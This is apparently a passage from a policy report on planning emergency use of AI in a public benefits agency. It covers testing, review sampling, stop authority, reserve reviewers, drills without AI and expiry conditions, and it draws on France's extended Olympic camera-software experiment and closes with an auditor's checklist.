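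Writing the list takes little besides managers' time. The list is most likely to fail if it only names tasks that AI may not do. When a third of the caseworkers have gone, somebody still has to decide the refusals, and a director with no other plan may hand them to AI. For each task it reserves for people, the agency should therefore name the staff who will move to it and the work they will leave undone. Managers also need to revise the list at least once a year, because AI may have become able to do tasks that were too hard for it the year before.

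### Test on unfamiliar cases

Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a system may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically in truly new conditions. Even an ordinary dataset shift, like those in hospitals in 2020, can make a tool's average accuracy misleading.

Suppose the agency's system makes mistakes on 2% of employees' claims and 10% of self-employed people's. If the self-employed make up a tenth of applicants, the overall error rate is 2.8%. A recession that raises their share to 40% would push it to 5.2%, even if the software stayed the same. The director would not have learned of this risk from a test that reported only the average error rate.

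The agency can build a harder test from claims it received in the last recession. It can also alter recent claims, for example by removing documents or adding a second job. Experienced caseworkers then have to work out the right answer for each claim. At an hour per claim, a test set of 1,000 takes one caseworker almost seven months. The agency can spare that time in a normal year, but doing so during an emergency is nearly impossible.

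Even an event with a known date can leave too little time. France used AI software to scan security cameras for signs of danger at the 2024 Olympics. The deputy who later reviewed a bill on the 2030 Games for the National Assembly's law committee said time had run short in 2024, and gave this software as one of two examples.

The agency can use its contract to require advance notice of new versions and keep a few hundred test claims secret, so that it can quickly test each version on cases the supplier has never seen. No test will cover a shock that nobody imagined, so the agency also needs a way to notice errors after the system is in use.

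### Write the emergency terms

The agency's lawyers can draft the terms in advance and leave only the start date blank. The terms need to cover the following points.

- **Scope.** They name the type of claim, the version of the system and the highest number of claims it may decide each month.
- **Logging.** For every claim, the agency stores the documents the system used, its result, its version and any change a person made.
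- **Review.** People approve every refusal and check a random sample of the claims that AI grants alone.
- **Notice and appeal.** Each letter tells the applicant that AI took part in the decision and how to reach a person who can change it.
- **Stopping.** A named employee, with a deputy, can switch the system off without asking the director.

A narrow scope makes better use of the same reviewers. At the peak, AI handles 10,400 claims a month and reviewers can check 4,000. If AI recommends refusing a fifth of the claims, reviewers have 2,080 refusals to approve. That leaves time to check another 400 claims at random and 1,520 that look risky. The other 6,400 still go unchecked, but they are all grants, so some may be too small but none leaves an eligible applicant with nothing.

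The random sample is for estimating how often the system is wrong overall, which reviewers can't do from claims they chose for looking risky. If 4% of the grants are wrong, a sample of 400 will usually give a figure between 2% and 6%. A sample of 100 could easily give anything from 0% to 8%.

The agency can also decide in advance how many errors will stop the system. Suppose caseworkers make mistakes on 3% of claims, and the agency will stop the system if reviewers find 24 or more errors in a month's sample of 400 claims. A system as accurate as the caseworkers would almost never reach 24 by chance, while one that was wrong on 8% of claims would reach it in about 19 months out of 20.

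The employee who can stop the system needs clear authority to do so. During the WannaCry attack, which locked computers and demanded a ransom, some English hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. Chatham House found that crisis responses fragment or stall when people dispute who is in charge. The agency also needs people who can take over the claims, because without them the employee will hesitate to stop the system, even with clear authority.

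### Keep reviewers in reserve

A reserve can consist of retired caseworkers and trained staff in other departments. In the earlier worked example, doubling the number of decisions reviewers could check at the start cut unchecked decisions by 70%.

The invented agency needs enough extra reviewers for 6,400 checks a month. At 15 minutes each, the checks take 1,600 hours, or about 11 full-time people. If only two thirds of the reservists respond when called, the agency needs 17 people on its reserve list. Training each of them for eight days a year takes about 1,020 hours, a little over half of one full-time post. If a proper check takes 45 minutes, the list grows to 48 people and the training to 1.6 full-time posts. The agency would also have to pay the reservists' wages in an emergency, and perhaps a small retainer at other times.

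If a reserve of reviewers starts work within two weeks, about 3,200 decisions go unchecked before reviewers can keep up with new ones. Taking six months to hire reviewers instead would leave 38,400 unchecked.

The shock may also make reservists unavailable. An epidemic could keep retired caseworkers at home, and in a recession several agencies might call the same people. The list of reservists can also go out of date unnoticed as people move away or lose their computer accounts. An unannounced call-up once a year would show how many reservists can log in within two days and correctly decide a test claim.

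### Practise working without AI

Hospitals rehearse for computer failures, usually by switching to paper forms, and airline pilots practise engine failures in simulators. Both drills maintain skills that people rarely need. Sharma and Pursiainen call for simulation training and exercises for the operators of AI systems. They point out that stress narrows attention and makes misjudgements more likely, so a drill at a relaxed pace will make staff look better prepared than they are.

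According to Chatham House, the WannaCry cyberattack hit over a third of the trusts in England's National Health Service and cost the service £92 million. Hospitals cancelled appointments and procedures because staff could not see patients' data.

The benefits agency could switch AI off for one team for a day each quarter. The team would record how long it took to get started, how many claims it decided and how many it got wrong. If the team decided 60% of its usual number, the agency could handle about 12,000 of its 20,000 monthly claims without AI, and the other 8,000 would join the queue each month. The agency could then decide, before a shock, which applicants would come first.

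Four such days would reduce the team's yearly output by less than 1%. The agency would also learn whether its own caseworkers are losing skill, which it can't determine from the mixed evidence on colonoscopy. But most computer failures in hospitals are short, whereas a benefits agency might have to work without AI for months. One full week a year would test that better, but would raise the loss to about 1.5%.

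Managers can make a drill too easy, for example by choosing the most experienced team or announcing the date. A drill is also wasted if nobody has to fix the problems it reveals.

### France's moving end dates

An emergency plan also needs to set out how the use of AI will end. France's camera software is a useful test of expiry dates, although the Olympics were a planned event rather than a sudden shock. In May 2023, parliament authorised the software as an experiment at large sporting, recreational and cultural events. It was allowed to detect certain situations defined by decree and alert security staff, but not to use facial recognition. The authorisation was due to end on 31 March 2025, almost seven months after the Paralympics.

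The Conseil d'Etat, which advises the French government on its bills, describes the official evaluation of the software in its *Avis sur un projet de loi renforçant la sécurité du quotidien* (2026). The evaluation committee reported in January 2025 that the software's practical value was still uneven, as it was clearly useful for some kinds of event but not for others. The committee found no infringement of civil liberties under the strict rules of the experiment, and took no position on whether the law needed to change.

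Opponents stressed the weaker results. In the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du lundi 02 février 2026* (2026), a deputy cited passages in which the committee called performance hard to assess and the results for crowd movements uncertain. Both accounts describe mixed results, which could have justified either running a further trial or ending the experiment.

The third extension is part of a wider security law known as RIPOST. Its dates come from RTL's *Rodéos, protoxyde d'azote, amende pour consommation de stupéfiants* and *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (both 2026), and those of the other extensions come from the Conseil d'Etat.

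| Date | Event | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2023 | A law authorises the experiment | 31 March 2025 |
| 24 April 2025 | The Constitutional Council strikes down a first extension | None |
| 5 February 2026 | Parliament adopts a second extension | 31 December 2027 |
| 21 July 2026 | Parliament adopts a third extension, in the RIPOST law | 31 December 2030 |
| 14 August 2026 | The Constitutional Council upholds most of that law | Unchanged |

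The original end date did have an effect. The authorisation lapsed for at least ten months because the Constitutional Council found that the first extension was unrelated to the transport bill that contained it. The lapse therefore resulted from a procedural mistake, not from how well the software worked.

The second extension required a new evaluation by 30 September 2027. Parliament adopted the third extension more than 14 months before that deadline. By 12 March 2026, five weeks after parliament adopted the second extension, the French data protection authority was already giving its opinion on the bill that contained the third.

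The evaluation may also come later than planned. A government amendment published by the Assemblée nationale changed 2027 to 2030 in the paragraph that appears to set the report's deadline. If the final law kept this change, France could use the software for almost six years between the first evaluation and the deadline for the next.

La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) explains that the law also extends the software experiment from events to the surroundings of buildings and public places at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence. Some authorisations can last three months, and officials can renew them for as long as the threat continues. La Quadrature du Net, which campaigns against the technology, expects its use to become almost permanent, although the government's amendment required officials to suspend an authorisation once its conditions no longer applied. As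 of September, La Quadrature du Net did not know whether the evaluation committee would continue.

The Conseil d'Etat gave a reasonable argument for the third extension. France will host the Winter Olympics in 2030, after the previous end date, and a longer experiment in more places could produce better evidence. Green deputies including Amirshahi and Arrighi wanted to keep the 2027 end date because no evaluation had convincingly shown that the software worked. Waiting for the 2027 report would have addressed much of their objection and still left more than two years to prepare for the Games.

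### Make renewal depend on evidence

France's law required a report, but no result in the report could end the experiment, and parliament could extend it before the report was ready. An expiry date like this makes politicians vote again and gives opponents a chance to object, but it does not make the decision depend on how well the system works.

The benefits agency can add the missing conditions to its emergency terms:

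1. AI loses permission to decide claims on a fixed date unless someone renews it.
2. An independent evaluator publishes results at least 30 days before any renewal.
3. The agency sets the highest acceptable error rate before the system starts, and a worse result rules out renewal.
4. A renewal can't add new types of claim. Those need their own tests.
5. Someone other than the director who wants to keep the system decides.

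Utah's prescribing pilots already use a condition like the third to decide when to move to lighter review. Chatham House describes a similar rule in banking supervision. Under a classification of the world's most important banks, introduced after the financial crisis, a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements. An agency could likewise require more reviewers as soon as AI decides more than a fixed share of claims.

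Nobody can bind a parliament this way, because it can change its own law. A director can also rewrite an internal policy, so the conditions are safer somewhere the director does not control, such as a regulator's permission or a contract that stops payment to the supplier on the expiry date. Even then, the date is credible only if the agency has the staff to take the claims back.

### Objections to planning ahead

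Terms written in advance could make rash deployment easier. A director who would hesitate to improvise might feel safe using a plan that lawyers had already approved. The Conseil d'État warns of a similar pattern in French security law, where governments justify strict measures by citing exceptional circumstances and later make them permanent or extend them in stages.

This objection is strong against a plan that only gives permission. But without a plan, a director can still use a waiver, as the US federal rules allow. A good plan sets conditions on that choice. For example, AI could start deciding claims only if at least a quarter of the caseworkers have been absent for two weeks, the current version has passed its tests, and the reserve has reported for work. If any condition is not met, the agency has to find another solution.

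Strict terms could also lead to deaths, because careful testing can take too long, as it did at Stanford. The terms can be lighter for tools that only set the order in which staff see patients. A hospital could also start using a tool at once on a few wards and complete the paperwork within days, much as Article 46 allows for police and civil protection authorities. Neither solution helps with an untested tool that would decide alone who gets treatment, so strict terms would still delay it, and some patients might die as a result. The hospital can judge that risk better if it has already tested the tools it is most likely to use.

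The most practical objection to reserve reviewers is that they cost money every year and may never be needed, so they are an obvious target for budget cuts. Training them costs little compared with the 52 posts that AI could save the agency at the peak. To protect the reserve, the agency can cap the number of claims AI may decide each month at the number that reviewers and reservists together can check. With the full reserve, the cap is 10,400 claims. If the finance office halves the reserve, the cap falls to 7,200, and the office has to count the lost savings as part of the cut's cost. A government in serious financial trouble might abolish the cap as well, but it would have to do so openly.

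Chatham House gives another reason to prepare early. After the financial crisis, poorer countries had little influence on the new rules, even though it had affected them too. Applicants and caseworkers at a benefits agency are in a similar position. They can comment on draft terms in a normal year, but a director facing a doubled queue is unlikely to consult them.

### A checklist for auditors

An auditor can use this table before a shock. The last column lists evidence that an institution might offer but that should not count.

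| Item | Evidence that satisfies it | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Task list | A signed list less than a year old that names who will do each task reserved for people | A statement of principles |
| Tests | Error rates for the version in use, by type of case, including cases from a past shock | The supplier's average accuracy |
| Logging | Full records for 20 decisions that the auditor picks at random | A description of the logging system |
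| Sampled review | A trial run with randomly chosen decisions, and a written error limit that stops the system | A low number of appeals |
| Notice and appeal | The text of the letter, and a test call that reaches someone who can change a decision | An online form |
| Power to stop | A named employee and deputy, and a record of one of them switching the system off in a drill | A job title in a policy |
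| Reserve reviewers | The number who logged in and correctly decided a test case in an unannounced call-up this year | A list of names |
| Fallback capacity | Output and error rates from the latest drill without AI, and proof that managers fixed the problems | A manual |
| Expiry | A contract or outside permission that ends on a fixed date | A date the director can change |
| Renewal | A rule that published results come first, with the failing result defined in advance | A duty to write a report |
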